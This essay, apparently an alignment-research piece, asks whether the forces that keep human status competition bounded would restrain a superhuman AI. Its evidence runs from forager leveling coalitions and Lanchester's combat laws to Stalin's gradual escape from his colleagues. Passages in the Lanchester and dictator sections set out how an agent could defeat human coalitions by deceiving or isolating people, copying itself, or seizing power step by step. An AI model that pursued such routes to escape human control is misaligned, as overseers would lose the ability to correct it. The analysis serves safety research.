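# Why human status competition stays bounded, and whether the same limits would hold a superhuman agent

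## What status competition is, and what could limit it

Status competition is the effort people make to gain respect and rank relative to one another. It takes place in offices, villages, sports teams and governments. Much of it is harmless or useful. For example, a researcher may master a difficult technique partly so that her colleagues will think more of her. Some of it ends in violence, but nearly all of it has limits. Most people want to be respected by those around them, and few try to rise above everyone else by any means available.

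Human status competition may stay bounded because other people push back, because the body tires or ages, or because the wish for rank runs out or conscience restrains it. In ordinary life these limits work together, and nobody needs to know which matters most. But knowing would matter a great deal if an artificial agent had something like a human desire for status and no human could push back against it.

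### Status, dominance and prestige

Status is the respect, admiration and deference that others give a person. It exists in other people's judgment, so nobody can simply take it. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, describe it as one side of an exchange in which people defer to someone who seems able and willing to help them reach their goals. Seeming able and willing is enough, at least for a while, so a confident person with little skill can gain a good deal of respect. Status is also local to a group, so the same woman may rank high at work and low in her family.

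Power, the ability to influence others by controlling resources or punishing them, is separate from status. A supervisor who owes his job to nepotism can have plenty of power over subordinates who do not respect him.

People can reach high rank through dominance, which is rank that a person holds by force or threat, or through prestige, which is rank that others freely grant for skill, knowledge or generosity. Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, explain prestige by the way humans learn from one another. In their account, natural selection favored people who could identify and copy the most successful individuals, and learners defer to good models in exchange for the chance to watch them up close. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* states that, on this account, dominance is common across social species and prestige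 is unique to humans.

Researchers disagree about how well dominance works among humans. Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013), in *Two Ways to the Top*, present both dominance and prestige as viable routes to status. A later review, *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, finds the two distinct and effective in North American samples and in small traditional communities, but also points to critics. Anderson and colleagues are more doubtful, noting that many findings count against the idea that intimidation brings influence, and they leave dominance out of their review.

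The status drive is the motive to gain and keep status for its own sake. It may be more than one motive. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces social behavior, offered a current guess about this in the discussion of his *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025). He suggested that prestige-seeking comes mainly from a wish for approval and dominance-seeking from some other drive, which may be strong in certain people who care little what others think of them. If he is right, a limit on one kind of status-seeking may have no effect on the other.

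### Whether the desire for status is fundamental

When people want something only as a means to an end, they stop wanting it once they have reached that end. A person who seeks promotion only for the salary will lose interest once the money comes from elsewhere. Several psychologists have thought that people pursue status in this way, as a means of being liked and accepted. If they are right, the limits on status-seeking are fairly easy to explain, because a person who felt sufficiently liked and accepted would have no further use for rank.

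Anderson and colleagues test the opposite view. Drawing on earlier theories of motivation, they set four criteria for a fundamental motive. Satisfying it must affect long-term well-being and health as well as passing mood. It must drive a wide range of behavior and must not derive from another motive. It must also appear in people of different cultures, ages, sexes and personalities, though its strength may vary. They derive nine predictions from these criteria and check each against research in psychology, economics, public health and the study of organizations.

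Studies fairly consistently link higher standing to greater well-being. Across friendship groups, workplaces and neighborhoods, a person's standing predicted happiness with an average standardized coefficient of 0.45. When business students moved from school to their first jobs, those who gained standing in the new group became happier and those who lost it became less happy. In a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, feeling respected predicted long-term positive and negative feelings better than meeting any other need the survey measured. More surprisingly, standing has also been linked to physical health. In one experiment, researchers exposed 106 volunteers to a cold virus and monitored them in quarantine for five days. Volunteers who ranked themselves lower in their community were more likely to develop an infection.

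Status competition ranges from petty office rivalry to homicide. One company gave all its vice presidents identical offices, each with a one-pen desk set. One man got a second pen, and within four days every vice president had three. In a British survey of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten said they would give up a raise for a grander job title. People would also rather be more attractive than those around them than more attractive in absolute terms. Threats to status provoke strong reactions. A meta-analysis of 208 laboratory studies found that tasks performed before a judging audience raised the stress hormone cortisol more than three times as much as tasks without one. A study of homicides between men in Detroit found that the most common trigger was a threat to someone's status, often in a quarrel over something as small as a turn at a pool table.

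Anderson and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence against the theory that status is a means to being liked. In every study that measured both status and acceptance, status still predicted well-being, self-esteem or depression after the researchers controlled for acceptance. People also protect their status in ways that leave them less liked. For instance, they avoid asking for help, although asking tends to make the helper like them more.

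The review makes a good case, with some weaknesses. It thoroughly compares the desire for status with the desire to belong, but it examines no other rival motive at length, so it could miss that people want status to serve some other end. Many of the health studies rely on people's own ratings of their standing. The review shows that these agree with peer ratings, but the correlation is about 0.5, so cheerful people could still be rating themselves too high. The review also notes that studies of rank within organizations mix status with power, and that cross-cultural research is scant. The claim that people want status for its own sake seems well supported, and it is likely but less certain that everyone does.

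The review contains much less about how the desire for status changes as people satisfy it. A correlation between status and happiness does not show whether the hundredth admirer adds as much as the first, and the review cites experiments in which a gain in status strengthened people's desire for more. Status is also relative, so when one member of a group moves up, someone else moves down. People want status for its own sake, others' success can always frustrate that desire, and there is no known point at which it is satisfied. These conditions ought to produce endless escalation, but they mostly do not, so something must be limiting the competition.

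In a laboratory task group described in the review, 88% of participants wanted the highest or second-highest rank. When researchers asked people about groups they already belonged to, such as workplaces, volunteer groups and sports teams, only 55% wanted to be at or near the top. Follow-up studies suggested this was because people opted for a lower rank when they believed the group expected it of them. These people apparently still wanted a higher rank, but they restrained themselves without anyone having to threaten them.

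### Restraints outside and inside the drive

An external restraint is a limit that comes from outside the status drive. Some are social, such as ridicule, demotion, or a leveling coalition, in which weaker individuals act together to stop one from dominating them. Others are bodily. Fights cause injuries, long rivalry is tiring and stressful, and everyone ages and dies, so even a very successful competitor has limited time to gain status.

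An internal restraint is part of the agent's own motives. The desire for status may saturate, meaning that more status adds little or no satisfaction. Guilt may spoil the pleasure of winning. Or the agent may follow a norm it has adopted, such as modesty or fair dealing, without expecting reward or punishment.

The line between external and internal restraints is not always clear. A man who keeps quiet in a meeting because he expects laughter is under an external restraint. The fear is in his head, but it depends on what his colleagues would do. The people who settled for a lower rank because the group expected it are harder to classify. They may have feared a rebuff, or they may have thought it wrong to claim more than their due. They would behave the same either way, as long as the group was there.

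Three questions about any proposed limit help separate such cases. The first is whether it depends on someone able to impose it, as a fine or a revolt does. The second is whether it depends on having a mortal body, as exhaustion, ageing and the caution that comes from knowing one can be killed all do. The third is whether it would persist if the agent never met resistance.

The question about resistance is the hard one because the answer may change over time. A person can be honest when nobody is there to enforce it, but still owe that honesty to having been caught and shamed now and then over the years. Without any such occasions, the habit might last a lifetime, or it might wear off. Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, presents this as an argument between an optimist and a pessimist and says that he went back and forth on it for a long time.

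### A simple inequality

A line of arithmetic shows how these restraints combine. It is an illustration and not an established model. Suppose an agent seeks the next rise in rank while

b > pL + c + g

where b is the value of the rise to the agent, p is the chance that others punish the attempt, L is what the agent loses if they do, c is the bodily cost of competing, and g is the inner discomfort of doing it. The units are arbitrary.

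Let b = 10, p = 0.3 and L = 40, and set c and g to zero. The expected punishment, pL, is 12, which is more than b, so the agent does not try to rise. An observer might well call it modest. Now suppose that nobody can punish it. Then p = 0, so pL = 0 however large L is, and the agent tries to rise, although its desire to do so has not changed.

Giving the agent a body and a conscience does not necessarily change the result. With c = 2 and g = 3, its losses total 17 while punishment is possible but only 5 once it is not, which is still less than the gain of 10. To stop this agent at p = 0, the physical toll and the discomfort would have to total 10. Restraints that are too weak on their own can therefore appear to work while punishment is possible, so the good behavior of people who live among equals is poor evidence of what they would do without equals.

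Internal restraints can raise g, as guilt or an adopted norm does, or lower b, as saturation does. If the value of a further rise falls from 10 to 4 as the agent climbs, drawbacks totalling 5 are enough to stop it. Punishment can lose most of its force while p is still above zero. At p = 0.01, with no other drawbacks, the loss would have to reach 1,000 to deter anyone from a gain worth 10.

The inequality simplifies by assuming that success is certain and that the agent knows p, which ambitious people often misjudge. It applies best to rises that others would resist, since someone who gains prestige by being useful may face little punishment anyway. It also treats its terms as independent, which they may not be. If discomfort comes partly from past punishment, g will shrink in the years after p falls to zero, because the seemingly internal restraint depended on external punishment.

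### What "superhuman agent" assumes

A superhuman agent here means a hypothetical artificial agent that could win any contest against humans, whether they act alone or together. "Contest" covers persuasion and organization as well as force, so even a leveling coalition of the entire human population would fail. In the inequality, p = 0 for any punishment that humans might attempt. The agent also has no ageing body, and although it would need hardware and electricity, there is no obvious reason why a higher rank should require more of them. The remaining possible sources of a limit are b and g.

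This definition is a stipulation, not a forecast. Byrnes similarly assumes that a superintelligence could disempower humanity if it wanted to. The definition does not cover contests with other artificial agents of equal strength, which might restrain one another as people do. It also does not specify what the agent wants.

An engineer might still have a reason to give such an agent human social drives. Byrnes works on the safety of brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI whose learning and motivation use algorithms like the human brain's. Its programmers would have to choose its innate rewards, and Byrnes starts from human social drives because they lead people to be compassionate, helpful and respectful of norms. He would prefer to leave out status-seeking, but he thinks norm-following comes from a drive for approval, which also makes people want others to find them impressive.

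## Forager bands that unite against a would-be boss

Leveling coalitions are easiest to see in small societies without police or courts, where people who dislike a bully have to deal with him themselves. The Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari Desert in Botswana and Namibia, called the !Kung in older books, are one of the best-known examples. In the 1960s they lived mainly by hunting and gathering, in camps where no adult could tell another what to do.

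*Eating Christmas in the Kalahari* (Lee, 1969) describes how the !Kung treated Lee, a visiting anthropologist who had far more food and tobacco than they did. To thank them for a year's cooperation, he bought an ox weighing about 1,200 pounds, enough to give each of 150 guests at least four pounds of meat. One visitor after another told him the animal was a bag of bones. A man with a reputation for fierceness warned that people would fight over so little meat. By Christmas morning, Lee was tempted to spend the day alone in the bush. But when the butcher cut into the breast, he exposed about two inches of fat, and everyone except Lee rolled on the ground laughing.

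They treated their own hunters the same way. A man who has killed a large animal must come home quietly and say that he saw almost nothing. The people who help carry the meat complain about its size and expect him to agree. When Lee asked why they insulted someone who was feeding their children, a hunter named Tomazo said that a young man who kills much meat comes to think of himself as a chief and of others as his servants, and that his pride will one day make him kill somebody. He said the insults "cool his heart and make him gentle."

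The insults deprive the hunter only of credit, since everyone still eats the meat. They also worked on Lee, whom the Ju/'hoansi could hardly punish in any other way. He was the only source of tobacco in a thousand square miles and sometimes cut off people who didn't cooperate. Mockery nearly drove him away from his own feast because he cared what his guests thought of him.

Sometimes mockery was not enough. Lee's ethnography also describes a man named /Twi, who had killed other people. The community ambushed him in daylight, and the men shot him with poisoned arrows. After he died, women as well as men stabbed the body with spears, so that everyone shared responsibility and his relatives had no single killer to blame.

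### What people criticized, and how harshly

Killings like this were rare. *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen* (Wiessner 2005) provides better evidence of everyday restraint. Polly Wiessner, an anthropologist, took notes on 308 conversations in camps and villages of 20 to 40 people, about half of them in 1974 and half in 1996–97. She wrote down all the talk, trivial or serious, in blocks of three or four hours, except when people were drunk. Criticism came up in 171 conversations and praise in only 22. Someone praised generosity only once. Wiessner explains that praise threatens equality, because even thanking a person for meat implies that sharing it was more than routine.

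Of the 171 cases of criticism, 22% were joking, mockery or pantomime, 41% were outright complaints, 35% were harsh criticism, and 2% were accompanied by violence. In more than two-thirds of cases, the target was present or within earshot. People who had criticized someone harshly were also unlikely to share food with him until their anger passed.

"Big-shot" behavior made up 12% of the offenses, and groups of three or more people handled every case. They usually started with jokes and grew harsher if the jokes failed. A respected leader, one of the few cattle owners in his area, listened in silence while people accused him of acting the big shot and keeping meat to himself. He then remarked that one of his cows was behaving dangerously, slaughtered it and shared out the meat. People mostly left the lazy alone. Only five cases concerned low effort, although every camp had capable adults who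 produced much less than others.

Complaints made by one person got no visible response 63% of the time, compared with 30% for complaints made by a group. Wiessner estimates that only a third of the complaints received in silence changed anyone's behavior, and notes that people often broke the same norms repeatedly over the years. Criticism seems to have kept the wish to stand out in check without eliminating it.

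Status differs among the Ju/'hoansi, who regard some people as "strong", meaning persuasive and usually good at hunting, healing or music. Strong people drew about twice as much criticism as average people but kept their good reputations. Some lowered their own standing by getting drunk or playing the fool. In the 1990s one aging village leader faced a campaign to depose him, much of it about how much tea and sugar he consumed in secret. Each time his reputation was about to reach a new low, he killed a large animal and shared it, or performed brilliantly for tourists, and his influence recovered. He died before his opponents could remove him. The band tolerated prestige as long as strong people provided meat and good company, but it acted when a strong man began to place himself above the others.

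These numbers are approximate. Wiessner collected her notes for another purpose and did not sample at random, and a single offense could lead to several of the conversations she counted. But the forms of punishment were much the same in both periods, which were more than twenty years apart.

### Followers who dominate their leaders

Christopher Boehm, an anthropologist who also studied primates, had already built a general theory on reports of this kind. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), he used the term "reverse dominance hierarchy" for an arrangement in which a hierarchy still exists, but the followers together dominate their leaders.

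Before Boehm's paper, anthropologists mostly explained equality by conditions that operate regardless of what people intend. For example, nomads cannot carry much property, and nobody can keep a stable following in a band whose members come and go. Boehm accepted that such conditions may have powerful effects, but objected that none is common to all egalitarian societies. Some of these societies grow crops or herd animals, and many are not nomadic. He concluded that people in these societies keep them equal on purpose.

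Boehm's evidence was a survey of 48 societies around the world, from small hunting and gathering bands to more settled chiefdoms. He found that people control their leaders through public opinion, criticism and ridicule, disobedience, and extreme sanctions, up to assassination. Among the Hadza of East Africa, a resentful individual could kill a domineering man by stealth, at little risk. One Australian group got rid of a quarrelsome man by handing him over to another group's vengeance party. The Yaruro of South America killed a chief who had made his own deals with outsiders. He left out similar killings among the Gebusi of New Guinea, who executed people as sorcerers, because it was unclear whether they were consciously singling out aggressive men.

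The survey is good evidence that people in many places deliberately limit their leaders' power, but weaker evidence of how often they do. Boehm also argued that when followers stay vigilant and leaders know it, this control can become so routine that a visiting anthropologist hardly notices it. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because both open conflict and calm can be taken as support for it.

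Teaching notes on Boehm from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville list the sanctions he describes against a would-be boss, roughly from mild to severe, as cool greetings, criticism, ridicule, open disobedience, ostracism, desertion of the leader by the group, expulsion and execution. The milder ones are often enough. In his later book, *Hierarchy in the Forest*, Boehm retells a case from the anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with the Utku, a band of fewer than three dozen Inuit in northern Canada. A forceful man named Inuttiaq led the band's church services and began telling the congregation when to stand. People obeyed at first, but more and more of them ignored him until he gave up. They were somewhat afraid of him, because they thought a man who never lost his temper might kill if he did, but as a group they could resist by not standing.

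Briggs fared worse because she showed her irritation openly. She once threw a knife into a pile of fish in front of guests after slush fell into her typewriter. The Utku took any display of anger as a sign of danger, and they eventually ostracized her for three months. The case shows how early a band may act and how easily it can mistake a frustrated visitor for a threat.

In terms of the inequality b > pL + c + g, sanctions of increasing severity let a group deter people in more than one way. Ridicule is easy for the group, so p, the chance of punishment, can be close to 1 even though L, the loss, is small. Execution is dangerous and rare, so p is low, but L is enormous. An upstart who ignores ridicule also makes execution more likely.

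Boehm argues that the wish to dominate is common among foragers, but the wish not to be dominated is stronger. SIUE states this as a maxim: "Dominate if possible, but by all means avoid being dominated." Ryan Earley, who reviewed the book in *American Scientist* (2000), describes a permanent conflict among a tendency to dominate, resentment of domination, and moral codes that favor generosity. If this is right, foragers stay equal because each person's drive for status meets the combined resistance of everyone else's.

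### Colleagues who overrate their own standing

Unlike forager bands, modern workplaces and teams usually accept rank, but their members still react against someone who claims more of it than the others have granted. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* points out that rank can help a group coordinate. It becomes a problem when its holders use it for their own advantage.

Cameron Anderson, Daniel Ames and Samuel Gosling studied this reaction in *Punishing Hubris* (2008). They compared how much status people thought they had in a group with how much the other members gave them. Those who overrated their own status were less liked, and the others thought they deserved less pay, largely because they seemed to disrupt the group. Most people judged their own status quite accurately, although people tend to flatter themselves about many other traits.

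This helps to explain why, in the studies described earlier, nearly half of the people asked about their own groups did not want to be at or near the top. Overreaching has bad consequences for the person who does it, even where nobody would consider exile. Knowing one's status accurately is also different from being modest. A person who knows exactly where she ranks may still want to rank higher, and an agent that really did outrank everyone could claim the top position without overrating itself.

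### Why numbers beat strength

Threats of ridicule and exile are credible partly because the group can back them with force. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester developed a simple mathematical model of battle that shows why one strong fighter usually loses to a group. Let s be the strong man's strength, defined as how fast he disables opponents multiplied by how much damage he can take, both relative to an ordinary man. If he is twice as quick and twice as tough, s = 4.

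If n ordinary opponents come at him one at a time, Lanchester's linear law applies, and he wins when

s > n

The man with s = 4 can therefore beat three opponents in succession. If they all attack at once, the square law applies, and he wins only when

s > n²

The same man can now only draw against two.

The second n appears because a larger group does more damage each minute and also takes longer to defeat. Let A be what remains of the strong man, starting at 1, and let B be the number of opponents still fighting, starting at n. A falls at a rate proportional to B, and B falls at a rate proportional to sA, so sA² − B² stays constant. It starts at s − n², so the strong man is still standing when B reaches zero only if s is greater than n².

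A would-be boss facing 20 opponents needs a strength above 20 to beat them one at a time and above 400 to beat them together. He would have a strength of 400 if, for instance, he were 20 times as quick and 20 times as tough as an ordinary man. Humans do not differ nearly that much, so 20 determined people can stop any one person.

Real fights depart from this model in several ways. The equations treat a half-wounded man as half a fighter. If he instead strikes at full force until he drops, he takes 20 units of damage while he deals with the first opponent, 19 during the second and so on, for a total of 210, so a strength above 210 is enough. The square law also assumes that every attacker can reach him. Only a handful of unarmed people can crowd around one man, which brings the fight closer to the linear law. Boehm argues in *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic*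 that hunting weapons helped make equality possible because weaker men could kill from a distance. In Lanchester's terms, spears and arrows let more of the group attack at once. The equations also leave out surprise, which favors the group still further, as /Twi's death shows.

The most doubtful assumption is that everyone joins in. Somebody has to strike first, and the target may have friends. Suppose eight of the 20 take his side. Even if he doesn't fight, the other 12 face eight opponents. Under the square law, the 12 win with about nine people left (the square root of 144 − 64), so they lose about three of their own to remove one man. Boehm likewise argues that a group must be unanimous before it punishes a deviant, because otherwise his supporters may defend him and start a fight far more disruptive than the original offense.

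Wiessner's records suggest a slightly weaker condition. Everyone present joined in only 43 of 128 cases of group punishment. In the other cases, those who didn't join often sat quietly or talked about something else, partly so that the target would have enough support to stay in camp. Nobody in her records was punished for declining to join. In 19 of the 43 unanimous cases, the aim was to expel someone or depose a leader. A group apparently needs broad agreement for its most severe sanctions, while milder ones only require that few people actively defend the target. Dictators exploit this need for agreement when they keep their colleagues from conspiring.

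A superhuman agent's strength exceeds n² for any number n of humans, so it would not need to divide its opponents. A weaker agent could still win by deceiving people or cutting off their communications so that it faced them one at a time. It would then need a strength above n instead of n².

Copying itself would help the agent even more. Under the square law, m copies of strength s each would beat n people of ordinary strength when s × m² > n², that is, when m > n/√s. Beating 20 people would take 21 copies of ordinary strength, but only three with a strength of 100 each. Doubling the number of copies helps as much as quadrupling the strength of each one. Copies with the same aim might also trust one another more easily than 20 people with separate families and grudges.

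### Whether the coalition becomes the new boss

In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), the primatologist Richard Wrangham agrees with Boehm that men in early human groups combined to kill aggressive bullies. He thinks that over many generations this made humans less prone to violent outbursts. But a coalition that can kill a bully can kill anyone else, and in his account the alliance itself became the dominant power. Its members were roughly equal to one another, while everyone else had to obey the rules they favored or risk being killed.

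The Ju/'hoansi records partly support his view. In 1974 people ostracized a woman who had not tried to rule anyone but had had several relationships with men from neighboring Bantu-speaking peoples. Wiessner reports that Ju/'hoansi men felt threatened by such relationships because they left fewer women to marry. Unmarried young adults received more criticism than any other age group and seldom began it, while the elderly received very little.

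Other parts of the same data fit Wrangham less well. Women started slightly more of the criticism than men did, and men were the targets in 80% of cases where one person clearly began it. Weak people felt free to criticize strong ones to their faces. The most respected landowners held back in 28 of the 45 group cases where they were present. Distant relatives often joined in, so the groups were not mainly families ganging up on outsiders. The strong people of these camps were both frequent critics and frequent targets, whereas a fixed ruling alliance should punish more than it is punished. However, Wiessner mostly recorded talk, and the alliance Wrangham describes rests on the power to kill.

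Boehm can accept much of this. He never held that hierarchy disappears, and his later paper describes subordinates as "firmly (and dominantly) in control". He also mainly had adult men in mind, and lists personal autonomy for "all the family heads" as a benefit of the first rebellions. Inuttiaq could not make the congregation stand, but he could give orders to his wife and younger male relatives, and the band considered that his own business. Boehm and his critic disagree mostly about how many people the dominant group includes. If it is the whole community, each member can expect its protection as well as its discipline, but if it is a set of allied men, we can infer little from their equality about how they treat everyone else.

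In either case, the coalition can restrain any single member, but no one else in the band can match its power. Divisions among its members and their reluctance to lose useful relatives limit what it can do within the band.

### How far back the pattern goes

Boehm also claimed that nearly all humans probably lived in egalitarian societies before they domesticated plants and animals. If so, people evolved for a very long time under the threat of leveling. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki dispute this in *Human Social Organization during the Late Pleistocene* (2022), which covers the period from about 130,000 to 12,000 years ago. They reviewed evidence on people without agriculture from 34 regions and found many who lived in large, settled and unequal societies. Findings from 27 Middle Stone Age sites in Africa suggested to them that such variety is old. They propose that Pleistocene humans lived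 in many kinds of society, some with marked ranks.

They also doubt that recent nomadic foragers are a reliable guide to the distant past, and specialists on foragers have raised related worries. *The Evolution of Equality* (2024) stresses how much societies called egalitarian differ, and notes that scholars have sometimes treated the Ju/'hoansi as the typical case. In *The Dobe Ju/'hoansi*, Lee (2013) reviews the Kalahari Debate, in which some scholars argued that the Ju/'hoansi had long been servants of cattle-keeping neighbors and that servitude had produced their sharing and equality. Lee draws on the oral histories of Ju/'hoansi elders, archaeology and the accounts of early European explorers to defend the older view that they had been independent hunters and gatherers.

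Singh and Glowacki's evidence counts against a uniformly egalitarian past, and so against any argument that evolution must have built modesty into everyone. It does much less damage to Boehm's account of how leveling works, because the Ju/'hoansi could mock Lee's ox whether or not prehistory was egalitarian. Boehm expected ranked societies to appear wherever followers lost control, and he wrote of "potentially explosive political tension" inside every reverse dominance hierarchy. His theory predicts inequality among foragers if settled life and large stores of food let a strong man reward supporters while making it harder for everyone else to leave.

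Their later history also shows how much this restraint depended on circumstances. Wiessner judged that their informal methods would fail in a larger, less mobile society, and the Ju/'hoansi were by then settling in permanent villages, with alcohol for sale in town. Between 1993 and 2003 homicide rose enormously, and offenders faced few consequences. Alcohol probably accounts for part of the rise, so it can't all be attributed to weaker enforcement. Wiessner thought punishing people had become too dangerous for those once willing to do it, and government-backed councils of traditional leaders were beginning to take over.

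## Stalin and other rulers whose colleagues could no longer remove them

The Ju/'hoansi could stop a bully because no man can fight a whole camp. Stalin could not have fought ten colleagues either, yet by the mid-1930s none of them could contradict him, let alone remove him. Rulers like him are the nearest human case to an agent that need not fear retaliation. They gained that position because other people were divided and obeyed them, unlike an agent that could win by its own strength. But they show how some people behave once their colleagues can no longer punish them.

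Few dictators reach the point where their colleagues can no longer remove them. Political scientist Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) uses data he assembled on the authoritarian leaders who served between 1946 and 2008. Roughly two-thirds of them lost power by unconstitutional means, and regime insiders overthrew more than two-thirds of those. Insiders therefore removed nearly half of all the leaders in the data. The median leader lasted about three and a half years, although a few ruled for decades.

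Paine, who studies why dictators share power, notes that insiders are close enough to the ruler to prepare a coup undetected and complete it in a few hours. He calculates that groups with positions of power in the central government are 2.2 times as likely as excluded groups to carry out a successful coup. A dictator can keep rivals out of government to reduce this risk, but then he may face a rebellion from outside. A typical dictator's chance of punishment, p in the inequality b > pL + c + g, is well above zero.

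### How the threat of revolt becomes empty

*Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, an earlier article by Svolik, models how a few rulers escape this danger. A dictator shares power with a ruling coalition of the generals, ministers or party leaders whose support he needs. No court can enforce their bargain, so the coalition protects its share by threatening a coup.

The dictator begins by taking a little more than his share of power. He might replace an ally's protégé or put a friend in charge of the police. His colleagues see only part of what he does, and any single move may have an innocent explanation. If they attempt a coup and it fails, they will lose their positions and perhaps their lives. If they do nothing, he keeps what he has taken, and any later coup will face a stronger opponent. After he has gone unpunished enough times, a coup has so little chance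 of success that his colleagues would not attempt one whatever he did. Svolik calls a ruler's position contested while his colleagues can credibly threaten a coup, and established once they no longer can.

Some invented numbers show why sensible colleagues might let this happen. Suppose they revolt only when

qV > (1 − q)D

where q is the chance that the revolt succeeds, V is what they would win back, and D is what they would lose if it failed. Let D = 50. Each grab takes 5 from the colleagues and, once it has gone unpunished, lowers q by 0.1 from a starting value of 0.9.

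At the first grab, a revolt has an expected gain of 4.5 and an expected loss of 5, so the colleagues don't revolt. At the second, they could win back 10, but q has fallen to 0.8, so the expected gain is 8 and the expected loss is 10. By the fifth, the expected gain is 12.5 and the expected loss is 25. A revolt isn't worthwhile at any step. But if the dictator had tried to take all 25 at the start, the colleagues would have faced an expected gain of 22.5 and an expected loss of 5, and would have overthrown him.

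In practice, a ruler's colleagues cannot tell his first power grab from an ordinary appointment. They would revolt if they could foresee the grabs that follow, but a group that staged a coup over every doubtful appointment would not last long. Each colleague may also hope that someone else will take the risk, which is more reasonable when there are many of them.

Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that parties, councils and legislatures can make a dictatorship more stable by supporting power-sharing, but only while the ruler's allies can credibly threaten to rebel. A council that meets every week makes a power grab easier to notice, but it cannot stop one if its members are unwilling to act.

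Not every dictator can reach a position from which colleagues can no longer remove him. Geddes (2009), in *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals*, argues that the commanders of a professional army can credibly promise to support a ruler who shares power and credibly threaten to oust one who does not, so the ruler does best by sharing. Fear of overthrow can therefore restrain a ruler for a long time without anyone attempting a coup, much as ridicule did among foragers.

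The model implies that the risk of a coup falls over time for a ruler who survives his early years. That pattern alone would be weak evidence for the model, because a ruler whose rivals had little power from the start would also last longer. Records of what a ruler's colleagues could do at each stage of his rule are more informative, and the Soviet archives contain some.

### Stalin's colleagues lose their hold on him

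The Politburo, which had ten full members in 1932, was the highest decision-making body in the Soviet Communist Party. The larger Central Committee formally elected its members and could in principle replace them. Stalin became the party's General Secretary in 1922, and when Lenin died in 1924, he was one of several possible successors. The historian Rees, in *Leaders and Their Institutions*, judges from the archives that well-informed people already considered Stalin the favorite.

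Stalin faced his opponents one group at a time, and each group objected most loudly when he moved against it. Between 1923 and 1925, Trotsky repeatedly objected that Stalin and his allies settled important decisions before the Politburo met. Kamenev, who had sided with Stalin against Trotsky, later denounced Stalin's near-dictatorial powers as General Secretary. In 1928 Stalin outmaneuvered the party's right wing, which had supported him against Kamenev, by giving votes in the Politburo to members of the party's disciplinary commission.

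Until September 1929, the Politburo met almost every Thursday. Rees gives the number of formal meetings in later years:

| Year | Politburo meetings |
|---|---|
| 1932 | 47 |
| 1933 | 24 |
| 1934 | 18 |
| 1935 | 15 |
| 1936 | 9 |
| 1937 | 6, all before July |
| 1938 | 4 |
| 1939 | 2 |
| 1940 | 2 |

Officials consulted the members individually between meetings. The members could object but rarely did. Real decisions moved to Stalin's private office, where he met senior officials almost daily and could leave out anyone he chose. His closest deputies, Molotov and Kaganovich, argued with him about details but did not contradict him. They flattered him and assured him that they had followed his orders.

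The decline had other causes besides a power grab. Rees mentions the famine of 1932–33, the threat of war with Japan and Germany, and a cumbersome way of making decisions. Stalin had worried in 1931 that the Politburo was becoming a rubber stamp for the ministries. Whatever the reasons, his colleagues lost their regular occasions to compare notes and act together. Rees dates Stalin's personal dictatorship to 1933 and argues that from then on no mechanism existed for outvoting or removing him.

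Mass killing of the party elite came afterward. The Central Committee had the formal power to replace the Politburo. In the speech *On the Cult of Personality and Its Consequences*, Nikita Khrushchev (1956) reported that Stalin's police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidate members elected to the committee in 1934, or 70%, mostly in 1937 and 1938. They also arrested 1,108 of the 1,966 delegates to the congress that had elected it.

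Khrushchev had a personal interest in blaming Stalin's character, because he had risen under Stalin and the speech spared the surviving leaders blame. He said that most Politburo members had not known enough about one postwar purge, the Leningrad affair, to intervene. This excuse is convenient, but it also fits Svolik's account, in which secrecy keeps colleagues from acting in time.

### Whether Stalin killed from security or from fear

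Rees reports that the archives have yielded no evidence that the Politburo ever blocked Stalin. They have also yielded none for an older story that delegates in 1934 secretly discussed replacing him with Sergei Kirov, the party chief in Leningrad, which would have made the purge a response to a real threat. The organized opposition had been weak for years. Khrushchev recalled that it won about 4,000 votes in a party ballot in 1927, against 724,000 for the leadership.

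The timing suggests that Stalin became more violent after his colleagues could no longer restrain him. A person held back mainly by pL, the expected punishment, would behave this way.

But Stalin may still have felt unsafe. Rees attributes the terror largely to the leaders' anxiety about whether the party and state apparatus was loyal and competent, while noting that its motives remain disputed. A ruler who overestimates the chance of a coup has a reason to kill potential plotters first. Potential rebels can therefore both restrain a ruler's ambition and provoke him to violence. An agent that knew nobody could harm it would have no such reason to strike first, so Stalin's example may overstate the danger from such an agent in this respect.

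Stalin is also an imperfect example of the desire for status, because he wanted power to carry out a program. His private letters show the same preoccupation with spies and wreckers as his public speeches. He did accept a great deal of credit, and Khrushchev complained that novels, films and histories attributed the victory over Germany entirely to Stalin's genius. It is hard to tell how much of this praise he wanted for its own sake and how much served to keep people obedient.

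Stalin also faced equals abroad, as rulers without equals at home usually do. When the Soviet Union quarreled with Yugoslavia in 1948, he told Khrushchev that he would shake his little finger and Tito, the Yugoslav leader, would fall. But Tito had his own army and party, and he stayed in power until his death in 1980.

### Death as the limit that remained

Stalin died after a stroke in March 1953, aged 74. His colleagues divided his offices among themselves. In June they arrested Lavrenti Beria, who controlled the security police and was the colleague they feared most, and in December a special court had him shot. Khrushchev gradually became the leading figure. In 1957 a majority of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, tried to remove him, but the Central Committee took his side. He demoted his opponents, including Molotov, whom he sent to Mongolia as ambassador. In 1964 his colleagues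 forced him to retire on a pension.

An editor's introduction to Khrushchev's *Speech to Closed Session of the Communist Party Congress* contrasts him with Stalin because he did not have his rivals executed or exiled. Beria is an exception, though Khrushchev acted against him together with the rest of the leadership. After that, leaders could lose a power struggle and survive, and the Central Committee could again decide who ruled. Khrushchev told the 1956 congress that since Stalin's death the Central Committee had been explaining why no party should turn one person into a superman.

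Torigian argues in *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* that the three factors in his title decided this succession, which historians have often called a victory for democracy within the party. If he is right, the survivors went back to being several powerful men who could threaten one another, rather than restoring a rule they had believed in all along. That change required Stalin's death, and it is enough to explain why Khrushchev was easier to remove than Stalin.

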